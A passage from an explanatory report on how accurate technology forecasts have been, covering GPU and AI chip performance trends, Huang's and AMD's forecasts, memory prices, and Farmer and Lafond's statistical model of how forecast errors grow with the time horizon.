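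The choice of questions also helps explain why computing and communication scored about 80 percent in Albright's evaluation of the 1967 forecasts, while none of the other eight fields scored above 50. Kahn and Wiener had listed innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the century, so each had 33 years to appear. When computing per dollar grows a thousandfold every twenty years, most uses of computers that someone can sensibly describe become affordable within that time. A forecaster can get the growth rate badly wrong and still be right that the product will exist. Kurzweil would have passed a similar test if he had predicted only that $1,000 would buy more than a trillion operations per second by 2019.

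Graders also differ in how they divide a text into predictions. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, an earlier exercise with volunteer graders, noticed that Kurzweil and the organiser had divided the same book differently. In the 2019 exercise, several of the failed statements were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The graders therefore counted Kurzweil's excessive optimism about one technology against him several times. His forecast of computing per dollar is a single statement, so it can count against him only once, however large the error.

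Vague statements leave even more to the grader. "X is Y" could mean that X is Y always, usually or at least once. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* expected charitable readers to accept vague predictions that stricter readers would reject. In Karnofsky's data, Heinlein's 1949 statement that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years was marked wrong. The person who collected the data thought Heinlein meant mass travel, since the passage was about retirement on the Moon. A reader replied that the words alone would cover any space travel, which began within twelve years.

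The same reader also challenged a mark as too generous. Heinlein had predicted that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent, and the data listed this as correct, apparently because of autopilots and a military command post. The collector agreed that this was a mistake and changed the mark to "ambiguous", though the reader would have called the prediction a complete miss.

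## Graphics processors and AI chips

Several long-range forecasts of computing per dollar were nearly right only because graphics processors (GPUs) improved much faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia, which now sells over 90 percent of the GPUs in data centres, introduced its first data-centre model in 2007. Its later chips do most of the world's AI training. Nvidia, its rival AMD and the research group Epoch AI have published forecasts or targets for such chips.

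### Why AI chips improved faster

A GPU draws a picture by doing the same short calculation for millions of pixels. It therefore needs many simple arithmetic units and little of the machinery that an ordinary processor uses to predict which instruction comes next. The same hardware suits neural networks because running them mostly involves multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and a chip can calculate many entries of the result at once.

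William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, worked on the 2008 exascale study. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, explained that, normalised to an older manufacturing process, a GPU spends about 30 picojoules on fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs, but only 1.5 picojoules on the multiplication and addition that follow. An ordinary processor spends about a hundred times as much on this overhead.

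Nvidia reduced the overhead per operation by making each instruction do more. In 2017 it added circuits, marketed as tensor cores, that multiply two 4-by-4 matrices and add a third with a single instruction. The instruction performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions, using about 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. The energy for each multiplication and addition pair falls from 31.5 picojoules to 2.2, a factor of 14.

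Shorter numbers help too. A 32-bit format can represent about four billion different values and a 4-bit format only 16. Halving the length of the numbers lets a chip read twice as many from memory in the same time. It also cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter because, as in long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Neural networks, unlike many physical simulations, tolerate the rounding errors, especially if the hardware stores a scaling factor for each small group of numbers.

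The chips also got bigger and hotter. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's first data-centre GPU drew 171 watts, while the 2025 B300 draws 1,100. The newest models consist of two pieces of silicon, each about as large as chipmaking machines can print, and Nvidia counts the pair as one GPU.

Faster arithmetic is useful only if data reaches the processor in time. In 2016 Nvidia began placing stacks of memory chips next to the processor, where there is room for many more wires than on a circuit board. Memory bandwidth rose from at most 333 gigabytes per second in the previous generation to 732, and reached 8,000 in the B200 of 2024.

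One forecast of memory bandwidth was far too pessimistic. When GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, an article in the magazine Asterisk extrapolated the bandwidth of ordinary memory, which had risen 30-fold in twenty years, and concluded that usable computing for AI training could grow only threefold by 2030. The memory bandwidth of AI chips rose 2.7-fold in the two years between the H100 of 2022 and the B200.

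### Splitting a 5,000-fold gain

Dally's slides for the National Academies compare the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the B200, at 20,000 trillion. The ratio is about 5,100, and Dally splits it roughly like this:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (32 bits to 4) | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing process ("28 nm" to "4 nm") | 3 |
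| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2 |
| All together | 4,800 |

The factor for skipping zeros applies only if at least two of every four numbers are zero, so many programs do not benefit from it. The list also omits the increase in power use. The slides give an efficiency gain of 1,250-fold, which implies that the B200 uses about four times as much power as the K20X.

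The split also depends on the method. Dally's factor of 32 for shorter numbers reflects the energy used by a multiplication. But the speed of Nvidia's matrix circuits usually only doubles when the numbers get half as long. By that measure, three halvings give a factor of 8, which leaves four times as much for the other causes. Accounts of an earlier, thousandfold gain also split it differently. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article for Nvidia, Merritt credits shorter numbers with a factor of 16, while The Next Platform credits them with 4 and the chip's architecture with 100.

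Comparing the chips in the same number format is probably more informative. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the B200 does about 80 trillion operations per second, 20 times as many as the K20X. It also uses four times the power, so work per joule rose only fivefold in twelve years. The other factor of 250 came from matrix circuits, shorter numbers and skipped zeros.

The speed gain from the A100 of 2020 to the H100 of 2022 is easier to divide between higher power and better efficiency, because both chips have matrix circuits for 16-bit numbers. The A100 did 312 trillion operations per second at 400 watts, according to slides for the MLSys conference. The H100 did about 1,000 trillion at 700 watts, according to Dally. The 3.2-fold gain in speed therefore came from using 1.75 times the power and doing 1.8 times as many operations per joule.

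### Huang's 570-fold forecast

In August 2009, bit-tech's *Nvidia predicts 570x GPU performance boost* (2009) reported that Nvidia expected GPUs to become 570 times as fast in six years. The forecast came from a talk by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. His slides, Huang (2009), in *The GPU Computing Tipping Point*, contain a different claim about 2015:

- Ordinary processor alone: 1.2^6 = 3
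- Ordinary processor with a GPU: 50 × 1.5^6 = 570

Huang expected performance with a GPU to improve by 50 percent a year, or 11.4-fold in six years. The factor of 50 appears to be the speedup a 2009 computer got from having a GPU. It matches the result of Amdahl's law for an example elsewhere in the slides, in which 99 percent of a program runs 100 times as fast on the GPU: 1 / (0.01 + 0.99/100) ≈ 50.

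The 570-fold speedup is too high even on these assumptions, because a faster GPU does not speed up the 1 percent of the program that stays on the ordinary processor. If that processor became 3 times as fast and the GPU 11.4 times as fast, the whole program would run 1 / (0.01/3 + 0.99/1,140) = 240 times as fast as on the processor of 2009.

The table compares chips on sale in 2015 with the C1060, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of 2008. The K80 is a board with two chips.

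| Comparison | Gain by 2015 | Forecast | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| M40, 32-bit | 7.3 | 11.4 | 0.64 |
| K80, 32-bit | 9.4 | 11.4 | 0.82 |
| M40, 64-bit | 2.7 | 11.4 | 0.24 |
| K80, 64-bit | 37 | 11.4 | 3.3 |
| M40, 32-bit, against the press version | 7.3 | 570 | 0.013 |

Huang's growth rate was fairly accurate for 32-bit arithmetic, the format that graphics needs. It may have been more accurate than the table suggests, because Nvidia's official speed for the C1060 includes an extra multiplication that programs could rarely use. Without that multiplication, the M40 is 11 times as fast as the C1060, and the error factor is 0.97. In his presentation *Accelerated Computing*, Huang (2015) charted 64-bit speeds up to the K80, which make the progress look much faster.

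The forecast for the whole computer was less accurate. *A New Computing Era* (Kirk 2017), another Nvidia presentation, puts the growth in ordinary processors' single-task performance at 10 percent a year, half the rate Huang had assumed. With that rate and the M40's 7.3-fold gain, the formula gives a speedup of about 140 instead of 570, an error factor of 0.25.

### A thousandfold rise by 2025

Kirk's slides also include a chart of GPU performance growing 1.5-fold a year. Huang showed a version in 2017 that projected a thousandfold rise by 2025, without naming a starting chip. At 1.5-fold a year, a thousandfold rise takes 17 years, so the rise must be measured from about 2008. From 2017 to 2025, the same rate gives only a 26-fold rise.

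Counted from 2008, the forecast was far too low for 16-bit speed and too high for 64-bit speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's fastest chips grew by 68.7 percent a year, using 32-bit speeds for early chips that had no 16-bit circuits. Over 17 years that is a 7,300-fold rise, an error factor of 7.3. Speed at 64 bits grew by 41.2 percent a year, which gives a 350-fold rise and an error factor of 0.35. Even the 350-fold figure overstates the gain for Nvidia's B300, which has hardly any 64-bit circuits. AMD's best chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64 bits.

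The next table applies the 1.5-fold rate to four starting chips. In 2025, Nvidia's fastest chip at 16 bits, the B200, did about 2,500 trillion operations per second, and its fastest at 4 bits, the B300, did about 14,000 trillion. These figures exclude any speedup from skipping zeros.

| Starting chip | Trillion operations per second | Forecast for 2025 | Error factor, 16-bit | Error factor, 4-bit |
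|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X, 2012 | 3.94 | 770 | 3.3 | 18 |
| M40, 2015 | 6.84 | 390 | 6.3 | 36 |
| P100, 2016 | 21.2 | 810 | 3.1 | 17 |
| V100, 2017 | 125 | 3,200 | 0.78 | 4.4 |

The forecast was three times too low if the count starts in 2016, but slightly too high if it starts in 2017. The V100 was the first chip with matrix circuits, so a count that starts with the P100 includes a large one-time jump. A forecast of a thousandfold rise over the V100 would have been too high in every format, with an error factor of 0.11 at 4 bits and 0.02 at 16 bits.

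In 2024 Huang presented a thousandfold rise in performance in only eight years, from the P100 to the Blackwell generation. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) calculates the exact figure as 1,053, or 263 without the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. Excluding the gain from skipping zeros as well halves that to about 130.

A thousandfold rise in eight years is growth of about 138 percent a year, a rate sometimes called Huang's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that it can't be used to predict future progress, because the numbers chips calculate with can't keep getting shorter. Four-bit numbers can be halved in length only twice more, to one bit, which can represent just two values.

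### AMD's efficiency targets

In 2014 AMD promised to make its laptop processors 25 times as energy-efficient by 2020, and in 2021 it promised a 30-fold gain between 2020 and 2025 for servers used in AI training and scientific computing. It announced gains of 31.7-fold in 2020 and 38-fold in 2025, so it beat both targets by 27 percent.

For the laptops, AMD divided benchmark speed by typical energy use, as defined by the US government's Energy Star programme. That definition covers a laptop that is off, asleep or idle, so it leaves out the energy used to run the benchmarks. The 2020 chip was about five times as fast as the 2014 one, and typical energy use fell to about a sixth. The nominal power limit rose from 35 watts to 45, so work per joule at full load rose only about fourfold. AMD's measure is reasonable for laptops, which spend most of their time idle, but it doesn't measure operations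 per joule.

The server target was closer to that. AMD measured the speed of large matrix multiplications, at 64 bits for science and in shorter formats for AI, and divided it by the rated power of a server with four GPUs. It then weighted the two results by how much electricity each kind of server was likely to use in 2025. The 2020 baseline used an older GPU without matrix circuits, so the 38-fold gain includes the jump from adding them, as does Nvidia's count from the P100.

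The server target was still ambitious, because it required efficiency to nearly double every year, while the 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's fastest chips grew by 55 percent a year, or ninefold in five years. But AMD chose the measure and the baseline, knew which chips it was already designing, and could assign more engineers if it fell behind. Companies also have little reason to announce targets they expect to miss. Two successes suggest that AMD can plan its own products and leave a safety margin. They would be better evidence of forecasting skill if AMD had predicted something outside its control, such as the efficiency of Nvidia's chips.

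### When GPUs might stop improving

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to forecast the end of the trend in 2022. Their report, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, fits a formula to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 · log10(number of cores) − 0.40 · log10(process size in nm)

The model extends the trends in process size and number of cores until each reaches a limit. Process size stops shrinking at 0.7 nm or somewhat above, because a transistor can't be much smaller than a silicon atom. The number of cores stops growing when each core has the fewest transistors it can work with, probably one or two million. The median date is 2030 for the limit on process size and 2033 for the limit on cores. Speed then stays flat at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, in 32-bit arithmetic without matrix circuits. In most of the simulations, this plateau begins between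 2027 and 2035.

GPUs have only just entered that range. The largest graphics chip in Nvidia's *CES 2025 Highlights Deck* (2025) does 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and AMD's fastest data-centre chip of 2025 does about 1.6 × 10^14. Nvidia lists about 1.3 × 10^14 for Rubin, its 2026 generation. The speed of Nvidia's top consumer card doubled every 2.8 years between the RTX 3090 of 2020 and the RTX 5090 of January 2025, close to the model's forecast of 2.7 years. It is too early to tell whether the predicted plateau will occur.

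The forecast's main problem is that it treats process size as a measurement. Epoch AI acknowledges that process size is only a name, but uses it because it has moved closely with real dimensions in the past. On current roadmaps, the names fall below 0.7 nm in the late 2030s, about a decade after gates stop shrinking. The names can therefore pass the atomic limit even if transistors stop shrinking long before they reach it.

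Leaving out matrix circuits matters even more for AI. Using these circuits with 16-bit numbers, the H100 reached the top of the forecast range in 2022, the year of the forecast. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu explicitly excluded such circuits, so this wasn't their error, but anyone who used their ceiling as a limit on AI computing would have been wrong immediately.

### Growth per dollar and per watt

Del Sozzo and colleagues give the most detailed recent growth rates, based on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. The table compares them with earlier rates from Epoch AI, whose data include other manufacturers. The per-watt figures are each growth rate divided by the growth in rated power, which was 4.6 percent a year.

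| Growth per year | Total | Per dollar | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 62% | 41% | about 55% |
| 32-bit speed, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 51% | 31% | about 45% |
| Memory bandwidth, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 23% | 8% | about 17% |
| 16-bit speed, Epoch AI | 36% | 30% | – |
| 32-bit speed, Epoch AI | 28% | 30% | – |

The two groups' estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI tracks matrix circuits separately, while Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to them as soon as a chip has them. Switching is right for describing what buyers got, but it is risky for forecasting, because the fitted rate spreads the 2017 jump over the whole period and implies that similar jumps will keep coming.

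Growth has been slower since that jump. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose 20-fold in seven years, or 53 percent a year. The Next Platform put the V100's launch price at about $10,000 and expected a Blackwell chip to cost $35,000 to $40,000, so speed per dollar grew by about 27 percent a year. Rated power rose from 300 to about 1,000 watts, so speed per watt grew by 29 percent a year, roughly half the long-run rate.

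Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite a finding by Baily and others that the cost of a given computing speed fell by 24 percent a year. That equals a 32 percent annual rise in speed per dollar, almost the same as the 31 percent Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 32-bit arithmetic, though they present the 24 percent figure as very different from their own results. Growth of about 30 percent a year, a doubling every 2.6 years, therefore seems a better starting point for forecasts than 41 percent.

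All these rates are approximate. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its data-centre chips, large customers negotiate their own prices, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of the GPUs from their price analysis. The speeds are theoretical peaks, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that AI training uses 20 to 70 percent of the peak.

Whether the hobbyist forecast of a tenfold gain in operations per joule by 2028 has already come true also depends on the number format. From the A100 to the B300, operations per joule rose 2.6-fold if both chips use 16-bit numbers, but 16-fold if the B300 uses 4-bit numbers instead.

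### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 the price of memory rose even though the technology was still improving. Making the stacked memory in AI chips takes up factory capacity that would otherwise be used for ordinary memory for phones and computers. AI servers also need more ordinary memory around each AI chip. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), a consultancy's review of old forecasts, describes the result as a much broader shortage than forecasters had allowed for.

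Higher memory prices lower computing per dollar even if processors keep improving. Suppose memory makes up a fifth of a computer's price. If memory doubles in price and nothing else changes, the computer costs 20 percent more and computing per dollar falls by 17 percent. That would cancel about eight months of progress at 30 percent a year. Bajarin's firm expects the average price across all chips to nearly triple between 2025 and 2028, but this probably overstates the increase for any one chip, because expensive AI chips make up a growing share of sales.

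The original forecasts for the memory market were much lower than recent ones. Bajarin points to a public forecast from late 2023 of about $130 billion in memory sales for 2024. Actual sales were $165 billion, or 1.27 times the forecast. Another forecast, published in 2024, had sales levelling off at $214 billion in 2026, while Bajarin's firm now expects $550 to $570 billion. Neither 2026 forecast can be scored until the year's sales are known. Sales also depend on volume as well as price.

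## How forecast errors grow with time

Hardware forecasters usually publish a single number without an error range. A fair range has to widen as forecasts reach further into the future, and Farmer and Lafond worked out how fast it should widen.

### A random walk with drift

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. In their model, it changes every year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

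y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average change per year. A drift of −0.5, for example, means the cost falls 39 percent a year. The shocks n follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation K, called the volatility.

The more common way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of cost and treat each year's deviation from it as temporary. A random walk instead treats deviations as permanent, so they accumulate. If a shortage makes chips 20 percent more expensive than expected this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. The random walk also forecast costs more accurately on average, especially over short horizons.

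Someone with m + 1 years of data has m yearly changes and can make a forecast in three steps:

1. Estimate μ as the average of the m changes. This equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the years in between make no difference.
2. Estimate K as the standard deviation of the m changes.
3. Start from the latest value and add μ for each of the next h years.

The standard deviation of the forecast error is then

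K · √(h + h²/m)

The first term, h, comes from future shocks. The variances of independent shocks add up, so h years of them have a total variance of h · K². The second term comes from estimating the drift with limited data. The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and an error in the yearly rate is multiplied by h over h years, which adds h² · K²/m to the total variance. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the history, and at longer horizons the error in the estimated drift adds more variance than the future shocks do.

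K is also an estimate, so the errors follow Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With ten yearly changes, a 95 percent range extends 2.26 standard deviations in each direction instead of 1.96.

Real shocks also tend to carry over from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by making each shock the sum of a new one and a fraction θ of the previous one. Bad years then come in runs and cancel out less often. The variance of the error becomes

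K² · [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m−1)/m) · (h + h²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0, this is the original formula. For long horizons and long histories, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) simplifies the correction to multiplying the original variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond chose, the variance is 1.9 times as large, so the range is about 1.4 times as wide on a logarithmic scale.

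### What the formula gives for ten years ahead

Suppose K is 0.1 powers of ten per year and a forecaster uses ten yearly changes to look ten years ahead. The square root of 10 + 100/10 is 4.47, and multiplying it by K gives a standard deviation of 0.447 powers of ten. Multiplying that by 2.26 gives 1.01, so the 95 percent range extends about a factor of ten above and below the forecast. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons.

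| Horizon | 95% range either way, independent shocks | 95% range either way, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | factor of 1.7 | factor of 1.7 |
| 5 years | factor of 4.2 | factor of 6.4 |
| 10 years | factor of 10 | factor of 22 |
| 20 years | factor of 57 | factor of 220 |

A longer history helps. With thirty yearly changes instead of ten, the ten-year factor for independent shocks falls from 10 to 5.6.

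This K is realistic for computing, since it equals 0.23 in natural logarithms, close to the historical figure of 0.24 for the cost of a transistor. Transistors got cheaper so quickly that the trend amounts to a 150-fold fall in ten years, so even with an error of a factor of ten either way, the forecast is still for a large fall, between about 14-fold and 1,500-fold. For technologies that improve more slowly, the range can include no progress at all. The trend for solar panels was a fall in cost of about 10 percent a year, but Farmer and Lafond, using 33 yearly changes, still put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent.

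### The test on 53 technologies

To test the formula, they took cost histories from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Nearly three-quarters of these are chemicals or metals. The rest include beer, black-and-white televisions, DNA sequencing and four kinds of hardware.

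For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated μ and K from the five yearly changes leading up to that year, then forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Five changes are very few to estimate from, but a short window leaves more years to forecast.

The forecasts overlap, so one unusual decade can spoil dozens of them, and ordinary significance tests would treat these as separate failures. To account for this, the researchers generated thousands of artificial data sets with the same number of technologies and the same lengths of history, but with costs generated by random walks. They then forecast these costs in the same way to measure how much disagreement to expect by chance if the model were right.

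The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts. But when the shocks were assumed to be independent, the predicted squared errors were only about half the actual ones, a gap far too large for chance to explain. With θ = 0.63, the predictions fitted well at nearly all horizons. They were slightly too low one and two years ahead, but chance could explain the difference. After rescaling, the errors for different technologies and horizons also followed the predicted t distribution.

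Farmer and Lafond chose the value of 0.63 for θ to match the errors, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. When they estimated θ directly from the cost histories, they got about 0.25, and the predicted distribution did not fit with that value. The higher value may compensate for something else, such as growth rates that change over time. Still, a single adjustable number could easily have failed to fit all twenty horizons at once.

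Errors shrank as the researchers lengthened the history used for forecasting from four yearly changes to sixteen, so old data were usually still informative. Progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years, though few of the histories were long enough to check this.

The choice of technologies probably makes the method look a little more accurate than it is, because the researchers used the complete histories to decide which technologies were improving. They dropped thirteen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive, but a forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave it out.

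### How computing hardware compares

Hardware costs fell much faster than most other costs in the data, and they also fluctuated more. The last column divides volatility by the size of the drift, which shows how noisy each trend was relative to its speed.

| Technology | Years of data | Drift μ | Fall in cost per year | Volatility K | K / size of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 39% | 0.24 | 0.5 |
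| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 44% | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −0.36 | 30% | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | −0.45 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 57% | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 10% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Polystyrene | 26 | −0.06 | 6% | 0.09 | 1.5 |

Across all 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift. This line gives 0.40 for transistors, but the actual value was 0.24, so transistor costs fell unusually steadily for how fast they fell. Memory chips and laser diodes lie almost on the line. Computing's reputation for predictability is therefore only partly justified. A ten-year forecast of memory prices has a wider range than one for polystyrene, but the expected change is also much larger, so the forecaster can be more confident that the price will fall.

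### Wright's law

Extrapolating costs over time assumes that progress depends on the passage of time. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, costs instead fall with production experience, by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. For transistors, the estimates by Lafond and colleagues imply a cut of 44 percent per doubling.

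They compared the two laws on 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production figures, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. They used the same five-year windows and the same kind of simulated forecasts. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. The researchers also gave it the actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know.

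Wright's law and the law based on time alone nearly coincide because production usually grows exponentially. Cumulative production then also grows exponentially, and more smoothly, since one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. The natural logarithm of the total number of transistors ever made rose by 0.582 a year. Multiplying that by the Wright's law exponent of −0.849 gives −0.494, almost the same as the −0.498 estimated from time alone. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only if production growth varies a lot.

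Wright's law and time trends fit the hardware data about equally well. Wright's law left slightly less unexplained variation for transistors (0.226 against 0.240) and memory chips (0.380 against 0.383), but more for hard disks and laser diodes. Other researchers have found larger differences. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2012 study of 62 technologies in which production predicted prices better than time did at longer horizons.

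The choice matters more when production is about to change. If experience causes costs to fall, a government or company can speed up progress by buying more, and a slump in demand will slow it down. Moore's law gives the same forecast in both cases. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between experience and falling costs is well established but the causation isn't.

### Clock speed and transistor counts from 2002 to 2010

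Farmer and Lafond tested costs, but the same formula works for any quantity that grows exponentially. Clock speed is a harder test because its trend stopped. According to Intel's reference guide, the fastest desktop chips in each year from 1992 to 2002 ran at 66, 66, 100, 200, 200, 300, 450, 733, 1,500, 2,000 and 3,060 MHz. Where the guide groups later models under an earlier date, these figures use the speeds at launch. The guide also lists each chip's transistor count, so a forecaster at the end of 2002 could have extrapolated both series to 2010.

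| | Clock speed | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 66 MHz | 1.2 million |
| 2002 | 3,060 MHz | 55 million |
| Drift μ | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Volatility K | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Forecast for 2010 | 66 GHz | 1.17 billion |
| 95% range, independent shocks | 8.3 to 520 GHz | 26 million to 53 billion |
| 95% range, θ = 0.63 | 4.2 to 1,020 GHz | 8 million to 180 billion |
| Actual in 2010 | 3.9 GHz | 1.17 billion |
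| Error factor | 0.06 | 1.0 |

Transistor counts and clock speeds had both grown about 46-fold in ten years, so both were forecast to grow another 21-fold in the next eight. The transistor forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck, but the clock speed forecast was 17 times too high. The past figures showed no sign of this difference, and clock speed had grown more steadily than transistor counts.

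With independent shocks, the actual clock speed was well below the forecast range, and a speed that low had a probability of less than 1 percent under the model. Correcting for correlated shocks lowers the bottom of the range to 4.2 GHz, just above the actual 3.9 GHz. But a range from 4.2 to 1,020 GHz would have been of little use to anyone designing a computer.

One in twenty results should fall outside a 95 percent range, so one miss alone is not a reason to reject the model. Clock speed is also the best-known failure among hardware trends, so it is no guide to how often trends fail. The forecast missed because average growth changed when voltage stopped falling and heat became the limit. K measures only how much growth varied from year to year around a constant average, so it does not account for a change in that average.

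A break also produces errors that grow faster than the range does at first. If clock speeds had stopped rising the day after the forecast, they would have fallen below the range for independent shocks in the third year and below the wider range in the sixth.

Extrapolating from 1971, when Intel's first microprocessor ran at 108 kHz, would not have solved the problem, because it gives a clock speed of 43 GHz for 2010. Waiting two years would not have helped much. Clock speeds had already stalled at 3.8 GHz by the end of 2004, but the growth rate since 1994 still gives 34 GHz for 2010, because a ten-year average takes years to reflect a slowdown.

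Someone who forecast benchmark speed instead would have faced the same break in the trend. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the speed of single-task programs grew by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004 and much more slowly afterwards.

### Reviews of forecasts and methods

In a broader review, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) looked at nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts that used quantitative methods or had short horizons were more accurate. Forecasts from government documents were harder to interpret than others but succeeded about as often.

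New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 review for the US Department of Defense with very similar results. In that review, extrapolating trends was better than asking for opinions at predicting when something would happen. Carie Mullins wrote the 2012 review and co-wrote the 2013 paper, so their results shouldn't be counted as independent.

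The field matters too, as the high score for computing and communication in Albright's review suggests. But such scores don't measure the size of errors, so the 0.76 scored by the military forecasts that Kott and Perconti examined, at horizons of twenty to thirty years, can't be compared directly with a range of a factor of 57 either way. The experts who scored those forecasts were judging descriptions of future weapons, and a description can be broadly right even if every quantity in it is off by a factor of ten.

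It is less clear which quantitative method is best. Tsai and colleagues searched about 5,500 publications and found only 25 that described their data and tested their extrapolations on held-back results. Different methods won in different studies, including straight lines, S-shaped curves and neural networks. In several studies, the winning method was one the researchers had just proposed. Some of the tests were also tiny, such as a comparison for wireless technologies that used four held-back cases.

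One of the proposed methods, "step and wait", drops the assumption of smooth growth. It had lower errors than Moore's law and several S-shaped curves for 25 technologies, including computer memory, printers and batteries. The test covered only the last five years of each history, so it gives little information about forecasts for a decade or more.

### Adding a chance that the trend breaks

The simplest remedy is to add two numbers to the forecast, the probability that the trend will end and the growth rate after that.

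A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a starting estimate of the chance that a trend will continue. If something has lasted n years and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it lasts k more is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). By 2002 clock speeds had been rising for 31 years, so the rule gives a 32/40, or 80 percent, chance that they would keep rising for another eight. That leaves a 20 percent chance that the rise would stop by 2010, including a 6 percent chance that it would stop by 2004.

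If a break means that growth stops completely, the probability of a clock speed of 3.9 GHz or less in 2010 rises from under 1 percent to roughly 4 or 5 percent, and the actual result falls inside the 95 percent range. The central forecast hardly improves. It is still in the tens of gigahertz because the trend will most likely continue. This remedy therefore helps people who need to prepare for a bad outcome more than people who need a single accurate forecast.

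The 20 percent is a rough guess, and a single history can't improve it much, since a trend that hasn't broken yet contains no examples of breaks. Fitting more complicated models to short histories can also make forecasts worse, and Lafond and colleagues note that estimating even a second parameter often did. It would be better to count breaks across many technologies, just as Farmer and Lafond pooled the errors. Their θ of 0.63 may already partly account for breaks, because the histories behind it include several trends that changed direction.

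### Combining extrapolation with engineering

Engineering knowledge can do what past figures can't, which is to tell apart two trends that look the same. A useful check is to ask whether several extrapolations can all come true in the same chip. By 2010 the chip in the table would have had 21 times as many transistors as in 2002, each switching up to 21.5 times as often. If capacitance per transistor shrank by 30 percent in each of four manufacturing generations, the power formula C · V² · f gives this:

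| Assumption | Power in 2010 / power in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Constant voltage, new transistors as busy as old ones | 110 |
| Constant voltage, new transistors all in cache, using a tenth of the power | 16 |
| As above, but voltage falls by 20% per generation | 2.6 |

The forecast of 66 GHz depended on voltage continuing to fall, even with generous assumptions about cache. In 2002 a forecaster could have asked an engineer familiar with the leakage problem whether voltage would keep falling. The transistor forecast didn't depend on voltage in the same way, because a larger chip can stay within its power limit by running at a slower clock speed.

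One way to use such an answer is to extrapolate only until the limit takes effect. Someone who thought in 2002 that heat would stop clock speeds from rising in two years could have continued the trend to 2004 and assumed no growth after that. That gives 6.6 GHz for 2010 and an error factor of 0.59, though the right year is easy to pick in hindsight. A more cautious forecaster could keep the random walk and raise the chance of a break well above Laplace's 20 percent.

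The 2001 industry roadmap applied the same idea imperfectly. It allowed for a limit on how far designers could shorten the clock cycle, and its forecast of 11.5 GHz for 2010 was much closer to the actual speed than 66 GHz. Averaging the two forecasts would have given a geometric mean of about 28 GHz, which is less accurate than the roadmap's figure alone.

Engineers' warnings can also be wrong. A forecaster who listened to those who expected photolithography to fail in the 1980s would have abandoned a good extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond caution that experts share information, copy each other and may have a stake in the result, and that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They recommend using expert judgement alongside statistical forecasts. For hardware, that probably means starting from the extrapolation and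 departing from it only when an engineer can name a source of past growth that is about to run out and knows of nothing ready to replace it.

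## What hardware errors do to forecasts of AI

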